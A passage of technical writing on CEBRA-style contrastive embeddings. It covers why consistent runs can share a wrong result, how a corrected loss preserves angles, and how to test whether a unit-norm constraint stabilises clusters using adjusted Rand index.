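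Different runs can also produce the same wrong result. The preprint, *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022), notes that consistency concerns only the learned embeddings, not their relation to the true causes. Schneider and colleagues tested recovery on artificial data with known causes, and CEBRA did better than the other methods over 100 runs. But they used a version of CEBRA with Euclidean distance and no unit-norm constraint, so the test didn't measure recovery on the sphere.

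Training pairs in which some causes never change can produce such a shared error. Zaliaduonis and colleagues show that a loss corrected to account for which pairs can occur can preserve the angles. Retraining with the ordinary loss and the same pairs would not reveal the problem, because every run could distort the angles in the same way.

To measure whether the unit-length constraint makes clusters more stable, a researcher could train several encoders with the constraint and several without it on the same data. The researcher would cluster each run's embeddings separately, use every fit to label the same held-out inputs, and compare the average adjusted Rand index (ARI) among the constrained runs with the average among the unconstrained runs. Repeating the clustering with several seeds for each encoder would show how much of the disagreement comes from the clustering alone. Varying the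 training pairs as well would help detect errors that all the runs share.
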